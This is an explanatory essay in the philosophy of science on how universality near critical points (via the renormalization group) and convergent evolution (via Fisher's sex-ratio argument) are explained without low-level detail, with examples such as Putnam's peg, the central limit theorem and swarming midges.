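# Explaining universality and convergent evolution without low-level detail

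## What does it mean for an explanation to leave out low-level detail?

Scientists regularly explain how a system behaves without describing its smallest parts, even when they know those parts well. For example, meteorologists explain wind by differences in air pressure, without describing individual air molecules. Philosophers of science have disagreed about such explanations since the 1970s. Some think they are convenient substitutes for a fuller account in terms of physics, while others think the fuller account would sometimes explain less. Much of the debate concerns patterns that recur in systems with quite different internal makeup.

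A well-studied pattern of this kind comes from physics. In a closed kettle, liquid water and water vapour can exist side by side, the liquid being the denser of the two. As the kettle approaches what physicists call the critical point, at a temperature of 647 kelvin, the two densities draw together until the difference between them vanishes. A magnet does something similar: as it warms towards a critical temperature of its own, its magnetization fades to nothing. Near the critical point the density difference and the magnetization both follow a power law, which means that each is proportional to the remaining distance from the critical temperature raised to some fixed power. For the fluid and for certain magnets the power is the same, roughly one third. Carbon dioxide, whose critical temperature is less than half that of water, has it too, as Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*,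 describes. (RG stands for renormalization group, a mathematical method for averaging out small-scale detail.)

Most species with separate sexes produce sons and daughters in about equal numbers, although the mechanism that determines sex varies a great deal. In mammals the father's sperm determines sex, in birds the mother's egg does, and in many grasshoppers the males lack a chromosome that the females have. The geneticist R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of the equal ratio mentions none of these mechanisms. According to *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* (Sober, 2000), Fisher's assumptions, which include random mating, imply that the ratio should evolve to one to one and stay there. Roughly, parents who have more of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren, whatever genes incline them to do so.

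A complete list of the molecules or genes involved would not necessarily explain these patterns better. The physicist Michael Fisher (not the geneticist) made this point about matter. In a passage that Batterman quotes, he imagined a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for a fluid and produce the right power. The theorist would still not understand why the power depends on a couple of general features of the system and on nothing else. A second run for a magnet would produce the same number, and the match would look like luck. The same problem arises with the sex ratio. A full account of sperm production shows how mice come to have as many sons as daughters, and a full account of egg production does the same for hens, but the two accounts together do not show why the ratio is the same in both animals.

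### Two why-questions

Batterman illustrates this with rainbows. The bows in a rainbow always show the same pattern of spacing and brightness, even though no two rain showers have drops of the same sizes and shapes. An explanation of why one particular rainbow looks as it does may well have to mention the drops in that shower. But we can also ask why all rainbows look alike when their drops differ so much. Batterman thinks it arguable that explaining every rainbow there has ever been, one by one, would not explain why they are alike.

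The two questions have different explananda, or facts to be explained, and much confusion about missing detail comes from leaving the explanandum vague. Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, similarly distinguishes questions about a specific system from questions across systems. Ecologists can predict the growth of one population of foxes and one of rabbits from a handful of large-scale quantities, ignoring most of what each animal does. Their explanation leaves out detail, but it concerns a single system. Why two fluids with different molecules behave alike is a question across systems, and Reutlinger doubts that the ecologists' methods will carry over to it.

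Both questions presuppose that one can describe the same system more coarsely or more finely. Pressure is a higher-level description of a gas, and the positions and speeds of its molecules are a lower-level one. A trait and its genes are related similarly. The state of every molecule determines the pressure, but countless arrangements of the molecules are compatible with the same pressure. Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in the introduction to *Levels of Explanation* that dropping a few decimal places also makes a description coarser, but teaches nobody anything. They tie levels to the questions that people ask. For example, a lightning strike may explain a bushfire at the level of weather, and a changing climate may explain the same fire at the level of climate. These two explanations do not compete, whereas the lightning strike and a discarded match do. Levels in this sense need not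 correspond to physical size or to parts and wholes. Some philosophers would drop the word "level" altogether, but the cases of the fluid and the sex ratio require only that one description be coarser than another and that each answer some question.

Philosophers call a higher-level property multiply realizable when many different lower-level arrangements produce it. Money is a stock example, since shells, coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer can all serve. Sober (1999) describes the relation in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. Each arrangement is enough to give the system the property, but nobody can work out what something consists of from the fact that it is money. Physicists use the word universality for the sameness of large-scale behaviour across different materials, and Reutlinger treats the two terms as equivalent when discussing phase transitions.

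### The square peg and the round hole

The best-known argument that a coarser explanation can be better comes from Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). Putnam imagines a board with two holes, a circle an inch across and a square an inch high, and a cubical peg a sixteenth of an inch smaller than the square. He asks why the peg goes through the square hole and not the round one.

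One could treat the peg as a lattice of atoms, compute its energy, work out every path it might take, and deduce from particle physics that none of the paths leads through the round hole. Putnam grants for the sake of argument that this is feasible. A shorter explanation is that the peg and board are both rigid, and the peg's cross-section fits inside the square hole but not inside the round one. Each face of the peg is 15/16 of an inch on a side, so it measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too much for a round hole one inch wide.

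Putnam argues that the geometrical explanation holds for pegs of any rigid material, while the atomic deduction holds only for this peg, whose exact arrangement of atoms will never occur again. He also argues that the deduction obscures the relation between the two shapes among many accidental premises about the positions of individual atoms. He adds a remark by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that a good explanation survives small changes in its assumptions. The atomic deduction would have to be redone if some atoms inside the peg were moved.

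The claim is easier to test with the later concept of an intervention, which is a change to one variable alone, made to see whether another variable depends on it. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a generalization can explain only if it continues to hold under such interventions, but it need not be a law without exceptions. If we plane the peg down, keeping it a cube, until its sides are shorter than about 0.7 inches, it will pass through both holes. The peg's size is thus a difference-maker, a factor whose change would change the fact being explained. Rigidity is another, since a peg of soft butter could be pushed through either hole. Replacing the pine with brass of the same dimensions would not change which hole the peg passes through.

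Sober disagrees. He thinks a person who gives the atomic story has explained too much, not failed to explain. It would be wrong to say that the peg sticks because it is green, since the colour plays no causal part in what happens, whereas the atoms do. The peg would still have stuck with different atoms, provided its dimensions had stayed the same, and it would also have stuck in a different colour. But to conclude that atoms and colour are irrelevant in the same way, one would also want to test what happens when the dimensions change and every atom stays in place, which is impossible. Sober also points to medicine, where researchers who want to know why smoking causes cancer look for the carcinogens in the smoke. That search is still worthwhile if different cigarettes turn out to contain different carcinogens.

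For Sober, then, how much detail to give depends largely on what the listener cares about. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Sober has picked the wrong explanandum. Sober considers single events, such as one smoker's cancer, which the particular carcinogen does explain. The argument from multiple realizability is strongest when the explanandum is a type of event that occurs many times. If the question is why smokers get lung cancer, a carcinogen found in only some cigarettes accounts for only some of the cases, while smoking accounts for the whole class. How many cases each factor controls is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Ross adds that in some biological cases the factor that controls the most instances is at the lower level, and the reductive explanation is then better.

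The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Sober seems right that, for one peg on one occasion, the atomic deduction is long-winded but leaves nothing about that peg unexplained. It does not follow that the deduction also explains why pegs of oak, brass and ivory all stick.

### Omitted, misstated and unknown detail

An explanation can lack detail in three easily confused ways. Putnam knew that the peg consists of atoms but chose not to mention them. This is omission, and everything that remains in the explanation is still true. He also treated the peg as perfectly rigid, which no real peg is. This is idealization, a deliberate misstatement, which he defended by arguing that the error is too small to matter to the question. Finally, the detail can be unknown. A carpenter in 1500 could have given the same two-line explanation without having any idea what wood consists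 of.

The physics of critical points contains the same mixture. A physicist who states the power law for water omits the shape of the water molecule. The standard mathematics then assumes infinitely many particles, although a boiling kettle contains a finite number of atoms, as Butterfield (2014) observes in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*. Physicists have also left out detail because they did not know it. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau introduced the order parameter, a single quantity (the density difference in a fluid, the magnetization in a magnet) that tracks how far a system is from its critical point. In another passage that Batterman quotes, Michael Fisher recalls that physicists used the idea for superfluid helium without understanding what the atoms were doing.

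These cases are worth distinguishing because they call for different defences. A modeller who omits a detail needs some reason to think that it makes no difference to the explanandum. Idealizing requires more, because a false assumption can mislead in ways that an omission cannot. The modeller has to show that the result does not depend on the falsehood, or that the falsehood serves a legitimate purpose. Ignorance is the hardest to defend, because nobody can examine an unknown detail to see whether it matters. The defence must show that the explanation would hold whatever the detail turned out to be, and sometimes no such defence exists. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that philosophers fault explanations both for including irrelevant details and for black-boxing mechanisms that they needed to reveal.

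Deep neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, raise the problem of unknown detail in an unusual form. Such a network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before. Settings called weights determine how strongly each number counts in the combination, and a large network has billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly and repeatedly, using a great many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

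People call these networks opaque, even though an engineer can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication. We lack an explanation that a person could follow of how the network gets from its input to its output, and the printout doesn't supply one. The printout is roughly like the list of atoms in the peg example, except that we already have a two-line explanation for the peg.

### Fodor's puzzle

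The geometrical explanation of the peg assumes that the peg is rigid. It does not explain why oak, brass and ivory, which have little in common at the atomic scale, all make rigid pegs. Ross's answer about smoking leaves a similar gap. It identifies the factor that covers all the cases but does not explain why different chemicals should have the same effect.

Fodor (1997), in *Special Sciences*, turned this into a general puzzle about why there are any large-scale regularities at all when the physical events underneath vary so much. The special sciences are all the sciences other than fundamental physics, and they contain many reliable generalizations. One of Fodor's examples is Gresham's law in economics, which holds that when good and bad money circulate at the same face value, people hoard the good. In Germany in the 1920s, people hoarded gold as the country filled with paper notes. The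 physical events covered by the law vary widely, since people may pay by handing over metal, signing a cheque or making a promise. Yet the motions of countless particles, different in each case, "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties".

Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, traces the difficulty to a tension between beliefs that many philosophers hold. They believe that everything is made of physical stuff and that the laws of physics alone determine how that stuff moves, or the probabilities of its movements if chance is involved. They also believe that economics and biology have laws that nobody can reduce to physics. If physics already determines how every particle moves, it is hard to see what an economic law such as Gresham's law could add.

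Loewer distinguishes two views of how the laws of the special sciences relate to the laws of physics. On the stronger view, which he attributes to Fodor and finds immensely implausible, the laws of the special sciences are facts about the world in addition to the laws of physics. On the weaker view, physics generates all the lawful structure there is, and the special sciences cover the parts of it that interest people and can be studied in those sciences' own vocabulary. The weaker view is easier to believe, but it implies that the laws of physics produce the same large-scale pattern in very different materials, and it does not explain how.

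Fodor admitted that he did not even know how to think about the question. In a 2000 paper, Batterman treated it as a request for a scientific explanation. Reutlinger recounts that Batterman argued physicists could already give one for fluids and magnets near their critical points, because they had a method for working out which microscopic differences matter to the large-scale behaviour.

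## How does physics explain why different materials behave alike?

Physicists explain why different materials behave alike using the renormalization group (RG), a method that Kenneth Wilson, Leo Kadanoff, Michael Fisher and others developed between about 1965 and 1975. They average out some of a system's smallest-scale detail, rescale the result so that it is comparable with the original, and repeat these steps many times. Most of the differences between materials shrink in the process. Physicists have measured how alike the materials are precisely enough to rule out some tempting explanations.

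### The evidence

In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of liquid and vapour for eight fluids approaching their critical points. He expressed each fluid's temperature and density as fractions of their critical values, and the points for all eight fell on one curve, which Batterman reproduces. Near the critical point the curve follows the power law for the order parameter, here the density difference:

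order parameter ∝ (distance from the critical temperature)^β

The power β is a critical exponent, and it controls how abruptly the order disappears. Suppose a system moves to a hundredth of its previous distance from the critical temperature. If β is 1/2, the order parameter falls to 10% of its previous value. If β is 1/8, it falls only to 56%. For fluids and for uniaxial magnets, whose atomic magnets can point only up or down along one axis, β is about 0.326 and the order parameter falls to 22%.

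The values 1/2 and 1/8 come from two theories. Mean-field theory treats each atom as responding to the average of all the others, and it gives 1/2 for both fluids and magnets. It therefore predicts that different materials behave alike, but the value is wrong because the theory ignores fluctuations. The Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising proposed in the 1920s, represents a magnet as a grid of spins. Each spin points up or down, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. On a two-dimensional grid the model's exponent is 1/8, and any real material in the same class must have that value too, as *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) explains. On a three-dimensional grid the model's exponent matches the one measured in fluids.

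The most precise figures for the three-dimensional model come from Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*. They used the conformal bootstrap, which rules out exponent values that would violate general consistency conditions. They report two other exponents, ν = 0.62997 and η = 0.03630, and the standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 gives 0.3264. Laboratory values are much less precise. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two measurements of β in fluids, 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002. They can't both be accurate to within 0.002, but neither is close to 1/2 or 1/8.

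Mathematicians have only recently proved anything about these numbers. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, pointed out that earlier bounds, which physicists called rigorous, held only at sampled points and up to rounding errors. He proved, with machine-checked certificates, that for any theory meeting a short list of assumptions, ν lies between 0.565 and 0.690 and η between 0.011 and 0.080, so β lies between 0.28 and 0.38. Physicists believe that exactly one theory meets the assumptions and that it describes both magnets and fluids, but nobody has proved this.

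Superfluid helium belongs to a different class, because its order parameter has two components instead of one. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reports that theory and simulation agree for this class but differ in the fourth digit from a very precise experiment, and that nobody knows why.

### Adding up random numbers

Renormalizing a magnet takes heavy mathematics, but a version of the same procedure for random numbers takes a few lines. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* uses this version to derive the central limit theorem, which is why sums of many independent random quantities follow the bell curve.

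Adding two independent draws from the same probability distribution and dividing the sum by the square root of 2 gives a new random number with its own distribution. The step can then be repeated with draws from that distribution. The addition discards detail, because the two values can't be recovered from their sum. The division is the rescaling, and it stops the spread from growing.

To follow what happens to the distribution, we can use its cumulants, a series of numbers that describe its shape. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance, which measures spread. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth compares the weight of the tails with that of the bell curve. Cumulants obey two simple rules:

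- The nth cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their nth cumulants.
- Multiplying a variable by c multiplies its nth cumulant by c^n.

Adding two copies therefore doubles the nth cumulant, and dividing the sum by √2 divides the cumulant by 2^(n/2), so each step multiplies the nth cumulant by 2^(1−n/2).

A coin toss and the wait for a bus are two very different starting points. The toss scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so it has two possible values and is perfectly symmetrical. The bus arrives at random, and the wait is measured in units of the average wait, with that average subtracted. It varies continuously and has a long tail on one side.

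| Cumulant | Factor per step | Coin, at start | Coin, after ten steps | Bus, at start | Bus, after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.063 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | −2 | −0.002 | 6 | 0.006 |

Ten steps combine 1,024 copies, which shrinks the third cumulant 32-fold and the fourth 1,024-fold. The higher ones shrink even faster. In the limit only the variance is left, so the result is a bell curve, the distribution whose cumulants beyond the second are all zero. The bell curve is also a fixed point, meaning that the renormalization step leaves it unchanged. Adding two bell-curve variables and dividing by √2 gives the same bell curve.

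The mean, by contrast, grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so a slightly bent coin with a mean of 0.1 would have a mean of 3.2 after ten steps. To reach the fixed point, one has to set the mean to zero at the start, much as an experimenter has to set a magnet to its critical temperature. Physicists call a quantity RG-relevant if it grows in this way, RG-irrelevant if it shrinks towards zero, and marginal if it stays constant, as the variance does here.

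The cumulant argument accounts for the bell curve in both the coin and bus examples at once. It shows that repeated addition shrinks every difference in shape between the two distributions. Michael Fisher's imaginary computer could not supply this kind of explanation because it solved the equations for one material at a time.

### When the details do not wash out

The argument requires a finite variance. It fails, for example, for a lamp that spins one metre from an endless straight wall and flashes at random moments. Most of the flashes that hit the wall land close by, but a few land hundreds of metres away, and the variance of their positions is infinite. The average position of any number of flashes has the same distribution as the position of one flash. If we repeatedly add two positions and divide by √2, the spread therefore keeps growing. If we divide by 2 instead, the distribution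 stays the same, so it is a fixed point other than the bell curve.

Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010, *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*) showed that changing the divisor produces a family of such fixed points, the Lévy stable laws, and studied which starting distributions each one attracts. Amir (2019, *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*) obtained the same family by a simpler method. He also recovered three further classes by keeping the largest of many random numbers instead of their sum.

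The weight of the tails thus decides the outcome for the lamp, although it made no lasting difference to the coin or the bus. A detail is RG-irrelevant only near a particular fixed point and for starting points that flow towards it. Anyone who says that a system's details don't matter needs to have checked that the system flows towards such a fixed point.

The other condition is independence. *Analogies in theoretical physics* (2010) pictures the random numbers as spins spaced along a line and collected into blocks. In a magnet far above its critical temperature, distant spins are nearly independent, so the total for a large block follows the bell curve. Closer to the critical temperature this fails, because the correlation length, roughly the distance over which spins tend to agree, becomes enormous. In a fluid, the correlation length is the typical size of a droplet, and near the critical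 point the fluid contains droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside larger droplets of vapour. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that getting a limiting distribution from such strongly dependent variables requires regrouping them differently and using a different limit theorem.

### Renormalizing a magnet

Kadanoff's way of regrouping the spins is called blocking. For example, it divides a flat grid of 81 spins into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most spins in the block pointed. It then shrinks the grid until the new spins are as close together as the old ones were. The last step is to calculate how strongly spins on an ordinary grid would have to interact to behave as the block spins do. The answer usually differs from the original strength, and it may include interactions between spins that are not neighbours.

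Each possible magnet therefore corresponds to a point in an abstract space whose coordinates are the strengths of all its possible interactions. Blocking moves the point, and repeated blocking traces a path. At a fixed point, blocking leaves the interactions unchanged, so the system looks statistically the same at every magnification. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, remark that philosophers tend to think that an explanation accounts for a single event or law, or at most deduces one theory from another. Here physicists explain a feature of a whole class of theories by studying a flow through the space that contains them.

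Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies certain combinations of interaction strengths by b^y, where b is the width of a block and y is a fixed number for each combination. A combination is RG-relevant if y is positive, so that it grows, and RG-irrelevant if y is negative, so that it shrinks. The random numbers followed the same rule, with b = 2 and y = 1 − n/2. The three-dimensional Ising model has two RG-relevant quantities, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any external magnetic field, and an experimenter can tune both. All other differences between magnets shrink with each step.

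The critical exponents come from the same multipliers. According to Chang and colleagues' figures, grouping spins into blocks two spins wide multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 3.0 and the magnetization by 1.43. A magnet three times as far from its critical temperature must then have 1.43 times the magnetization. The exponent β is the power that turns 3.0 into 1.43, which is 0.326. The multipliers depend on the fixed point, not on the material that flows to it, so any two materials that flow to the same fixed point have the same β. Physicists say that such materials belong to the same universality class. Only an infinite system exactly at its critical temperature reaches the fixed point, but a real magnet close to that temperature passes near enough for the same multipliers to apply.

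Kadanoff illustrated this with a magnet in which λ is the strength of the interaction between next-nearest neighbours divided by the strength between nearest neighbours. Raising λ from 0 to 1 changes the magnet's critical temperature and the overall size of its magnetization, but not the exponents. Batterman thinks an explanation of universality must above all account for this stability under changes to the small-scale make-up.

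### Why dimension and symmetry survive

Dimension and symmetry don't fade under blocking as the other features do. Part of the reason is that blocking a three-dimensional array of spins always gives another three-dimensional array. Also, if reversing every spin leaves the original magnet's energy unchanged, the same holds for the block spins, because a majority vote treats up and down alike.

The number of spatial dimensions also determines which other features matter. Physicists often write a system's energy as a sum of powers of the order parameter. For a term containing the pth power in d dimensions, they calculate p − d(p − 2)/2. The term is RG-relevant if the result is positive and RG-irrelevant if it is negative. In three dimensions, the fourth power gives 1, the sixth gives 0 and the eighth gives −1. Powers above the sixth can therefore be ignored, and further calculation suggests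 that the sixth can be too. In more than four dimensions, even the fourth power can be ignored, and the mean-field exponent of 1/2 becomes correct. In two dimensions, every power gives 2, so this calculation rules out none of them. This dependence on dimension is consistent with a thin film and a solid block of the same substance having different exponents.

Even a slight departure from symmetry can change a system's critical exponents. In some magnets, the atomic magnets can point in any direction but have slightly lower energy along one axis. As such a magnet nears its critical temperature, it first shows the exponents of a magnet with no preferred axis. Even closer to that temperature, its exponents change to those of the Ising model, because the effect of the energy difference grows with each renormalization step. Physicists call this change crossover.

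Fluids lack the perfect up-down symmetry of a uniaxial magnet, because swapping liquid for vapour doesn't leave a fluid's energy exactly unchanged. According to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, this asymmetry adds corrections to the fluid's power laws that are absent in the magnet's. The corrections fade as the fluid approaches its critical point, and its exponents are the same as the magnet's.

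### Has anyone shown this for water?

The philosopher Alexander Franklin argues in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* (2018) that blocking doesn't explain universality. He imagines a traveller in a foreign country who finds that in every house the youngest child sleeps with its head lower than its feet. One family thinks this will make their son taller, another thinks it will make their daughter cleverer, and a third wants to keep the child's head cool. The traveller has an explanation for each house but still doesn't know why all the houses do it.

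Franklin thinks that blocking, which physicists call the real-space approach, leaves us in a similar position. It starts from the Ising model, which Lenz and Ising designed to represent magnets. Blocking shows that various features of this model do not affect its exponents. It does not show that water flows to the same fixed point, because nobody has applied it to water. One can translate a very crude model of a fluid, the lattice gas, into the Ising model, but then the translation connects the two systems, rather than the RG.

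Franklin prefers the field-theoretic approach, which starts with the order parameter averaged over regions much larger than the spacing of the atoms but much smaller than the correlation length. The energy then has three terms. One depends on how much the order parameter varies from place to place, and the others contain its second and fourth powers. Physicists call this formula for the energy the Landau-Ginzburg-Wilson Hamiltonian. Further averaging changes the sizes of the three terms, and any other terms one might add are RG-irrelevant. The result therefore applies to every three-dimensional system whose order parameter is a single number at each point and whose energy doesn't depend on that number's sign. Magnets meet these conditions, and near their critical points fluids do too, to a good approximation. In Franklin's terms, the argument identifies what the systems have in common and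 shows that it is enough to produce the shared behaviour.

Batterman replies that starting from the Hamiltonian assumes what was to be explained, that the atomic details don't matter. The Hamiltonian contains only even powers because physicists have already built the symmetry into it, and it is already an average over many atoms. He thinks the justification for using it comes from arguments like Kadanoff's, which start at the atomic scale, and he calls the idea of two separate RG explanations a myth.

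Franklin admits that in practice nobody can write down the RG-irrelevant terms that distinguish water from carbon dioxide. He cites crossover as indirect evidence that such terms exist, because in crossover physicists can match a particular term to a particular feature of a real magnet. In *Universality Reduced* (2019), he also argues that lower-level facts can explain why critical systems look the same at every scale.

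The two philosophers have found much the same real weakness in each other's accounts. Nobody has started from the molecules of water and calculated where water lies in the space of possible systems. If water lies among the points that flow to the Ising fixed point, the RG explains its exponent, but the evidence that it does includes the measured exponent itself. Franklin's version seems to leave the smaller gap, since it requires only the dimension and the general character of the order parameter, not a list of interactions.

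Michael Fisher might not have been troubled by the gap. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Goldenfeld, 2023) quotes a passage in which he denied that deriving the Ising model from quantum mechanics would be a great success, and asked which physical system one would be deriving it for. This is a fair point about the model, which isn't specific to any one material, but we still need a reason to put water in the same universality class as the model.

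### Simplicity at the start or at the end

Some similarities between materials take much less theory to explain. At low pressure, helium, nitrogen and methane all follow the ideal gas law, pV = NT, where p is pressure, V is volume, N is the number of molecules and T is the temperature in suitable units. In *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, a paper for the Philosophy of Science Association's 2026 meeting, Kohei Morita compares this law with critical phenomena. Different substances behave alike in both cases, so he thinks universality alone cannot make critical phenomena special.

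Morita distinguishes the simplicity presupposed in deriving the ideal gas law from the simplicity recovered through the RG. Physicists who derive the ideal gas law assume that molecules have no volume, exert no forces on each other and collide without losing energy. These idealizations remove nearly everything that distinguishes helium from methane before the derivation begins. With the RG, physicists start from a varied collection of strongly interacting systems and learn only from the analysis which of them belong together. Morita adds that one can also presuppose simplicity when treating the critical point, by using van der Waals's equation, which includes molecular size and attraction only as crude averages. The equation gives the mean-field exponent of 1/2.

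The contrast is useful but perhaps less sharp than Morita makes it. In a real gas at low density, pV/NT equals 1 plus a correction roughly proportional to the density. As the gas thins out, the correction goes to zero whatever the molecules are like, so a physicist can show, rather than assume, that the differences between helium and methane stop mattering. The more important difference may be that molecules in a thin gas hardly affect one another, so it matters little how they do so, while molecules near a critical point affect one another over enormous distances. Even then, most of the details make no difference to the exponents.

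### A test on swarming midges

The RG requires strong correlations and power laws, and some groups of animals seem to have both. Male midges swarm at dusk over landmarks such as puddles and cow dung. The swarm stays in place, but changes in one midge's velocity correlate with changes in the velocities of others far away. *Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions* (Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2021) compares an RG calculation with wild swarms filmed by three synchronized cameras.

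The dynamic exponent z connects time with distance. The time a swarm takes to lose a pattern of velocities grows as the correlation length to the power z. Doubling the correlation length therefore makes the pattern last four times as long if z is 2, and about two and a half times as long if z is 1.35.

The calculation produced four fixed points. They differ in whether the individuals propel themselves and whether they have turning inertia, a tendency to keep turning once they have started.

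| | Not self-propelled | Self-propelled |
|---|---|---|
| No turning inertia | z = 2 (ordinary magnets) | z = 1.73 |
| Turning inertia | z = 1.5 (superfluid helium) | z = 1.35 |

Midges propel themselves, and the way their velocities change over time shows inertia, so the predicted value for swarms is 1.35, with no adjustable parameters. Cavagna and colleagues measured 1.37 ± 0.11 in the field, and simulations of self-propelled particles with inertia gave 1.35 ± 0.04.

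The agreement is impressive but less decisive than it looks. The measurement rules out 2 and makes 1.73 very unlikely, but 1.5 is only slightly more than one standard error away. The case against 1.5 depends mainly on the separate observation that midges change neighbours about as fast as their velocities change, which doesn't happen in a system whose parts stay put. The measured value also depends on the method used to fit a line to the data. Ordinary least squares gives 1.16 ± 0.12, but Cavagna and colleagues reject it because it assumes that only one of the two plotted quantities contains errors, which makes the slope too shallow when both do. Their reason is statistically sound, and another method that allows for errors in both gives 1.32 or 1.34, though with larger uncertainties. They also admit that the calculation relies on rough approximations, including the assumption that a swarm's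 density never varies.

If midges lose even a little of their turning motion to the surroundings, repeated renormalization eventually carries the system away from the fixed point that gives 1.35 and towards one that gives 1.73. Cavagna and colleagues argue that real swarms are too small for this to happen. The system stays near the first fixed point for many steps, each at a larger scale, and the steps reach the full size of a swarm of a few hundred insects before the system moves away. If they are right, which details matter depends partly on the size of the system.

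Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026), in *Collective animal motion*, accept that the theory gets z about right but conclude that it doesn't describe wild swarms. The theory predicts that the correlation length grows with an exponent of 0.748 as the midges crowd together, but the measured exponent is 0.35 ± 0.1. It also predicts that velocity correlations from different swarms fall on a single curve at all times once time is suitably rescaled, but in the field they do so only at short times. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo favour their own model, in which a spring-like force holds the swarm together, and report that it comes closer to the measured exponents other than z.

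The data may also cover too small a range to settle the matter. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo cite a common standard that a power law should form a straight line on a logarithmic plot over at least a hundredfold range. The field swarms contained 69 to 781 midges. If the correlation length grows as the cube root of the number of insects, as they report, it varied only slightly more than twofold.

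## How does biology explain the same trait arising from different genes?

Convergent evolution occurs when similar traits evolve independently in separate lineages. For example, fishes in Africa and South America evolved electric organs separately. Selection can produce the same trait through different genes because it favours a variant for its effect on survival and reproduction, whichever gene is responsible. Biologists can therefore often explain why a trait evolved without knowing its genetics. They have also measured how much the genetics differs between lineages, and found that the amount varies a good deal.

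### Explaining where a population ends up

*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that has stood on a desk for hours. The coffee is 70 degrees Fahrenheit because the office is 70 degrees. This explanation leaves out how hot the coffee was at first and how quickly it cooled. Coffee that started hotter or colder would also have ended up at 70 degrees.

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, distinguished ordinary causal explanations, which show how an event actually came about, from equilibrium explanations, which show that it would have come about by any of a range of routes. One example is Fisher's account of the sex ratio. A population may have begun with too many males or too many females, and any of several mutations may have corrected the imbalance. If all these histories lead to the same ratio, finding out which one occurred does little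 to explain why the ratio is equal now.

The equilibrium resembles the fixed point of a renormalized magnet because many starting points lead to it. Batterman and Rice later argued that Fisher's model belongs to a universality class. However, a population approaches its equilibrium over actual generations, while renormalization is a series of calculations.

Besides finding an equilibrium, a biologist has to show that populations move towards it from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance. A pencil balanced on its point is in equilibrium, but a small disturbance would topple it, so we wouldn't expect to find one.

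### Fisher's argument, step by step

Darwin proposed an explanation for the equal sex ratio in 1871 and withdrew it three years later. Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, points out that this explanation assumed monogamy, although Darwin knew that gorillas and baboons are polygamous. Carl Düsing removed that assumption in 1884, and in 1930 Fisher added the resources parents use to raise offspring.

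Suppose the parents in a population have 400 sons and 600 daughters, who grow up and have 1,200 children among them. Every child has one father and one mother, so the sons have 1,200 children, and so do the daughters. The average son therefore has three children and the average daughter has two. In general, if m males and f females produce N children, the averages are N/m and N/f, so the rarer sex always has the higher average.

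A parent with ten daughters can thus expect 20 grandchildren, and a parent with ten sons can expect 30. If parents pass on a tendency to have sons, the tendency spreads and the proportion of males rises, which shrinks the advantage of having sons. With 500 sons and 500 daughters, both sexes average 2.4 children each, so a parent of ten can expect 24 grandchildren from any mixture of sons and daughters. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a population with more males than females.

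This doesn't depend on monogamy. If one male fathered all 1,200 children and the other 399 had none, sons would still average three children each. Producing sons would be risky, but Düsing saw that only the average matters to the calculation.

Taylor (2012), in *Sex, evolution and parasitic wasps*, proves that no other strategy can beat an equal ratio. He imagines one female, a proportion x of whose offspring are sons, in a randomly mating population with 2p other females who have equal numbers of sons and daughters. Taylor measures a female's fitness by how many offspring her own offspring have. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness of each of the others exceeds hers by

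(2x − 1)² / (2x + 2p)

A square is never negative, so she can't do better than they do, and she does equally well only if x is one half. The number of offspring per female affects only the constant factor, so the result is the same for a species that has two young and one that has 2,000.

An equal sex ratio may not be best for the population, because its growth depends mainly on how many females it has. All its members might do better if everyone had more daughters. But any parent who then had extra sons would do better still, so the surplus of daughters would not last.

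### When one sex costs more

The argument so far assumes that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, but Fisher's own conclusion was about expenditure, the resources that parents put into their young before they become independent. If a son takes 1.5 times as many resources as a daughter, a parent can raise three daughters with the resources needed for two sons. Selection stops favouring either sex when two sons produce as many grandchildren as three daughters. The average son must then have 1.5 times as many children as the average daughter, which happens when the population has two males for every three females.

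Eric Charnov put this into a formula, which Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, cites. If C_M is the average cost of a son and C_F that of a daughter, then at equilibrium

proportion of sons = C_F / (C_M + C_F)

In the example, sons make up 1/(1.5 + 1), or 40%, of the offspring. Parents as a whole invest the same amount in each sex, because two sons at 1.5 units each require as much as three daughters at one unit each.

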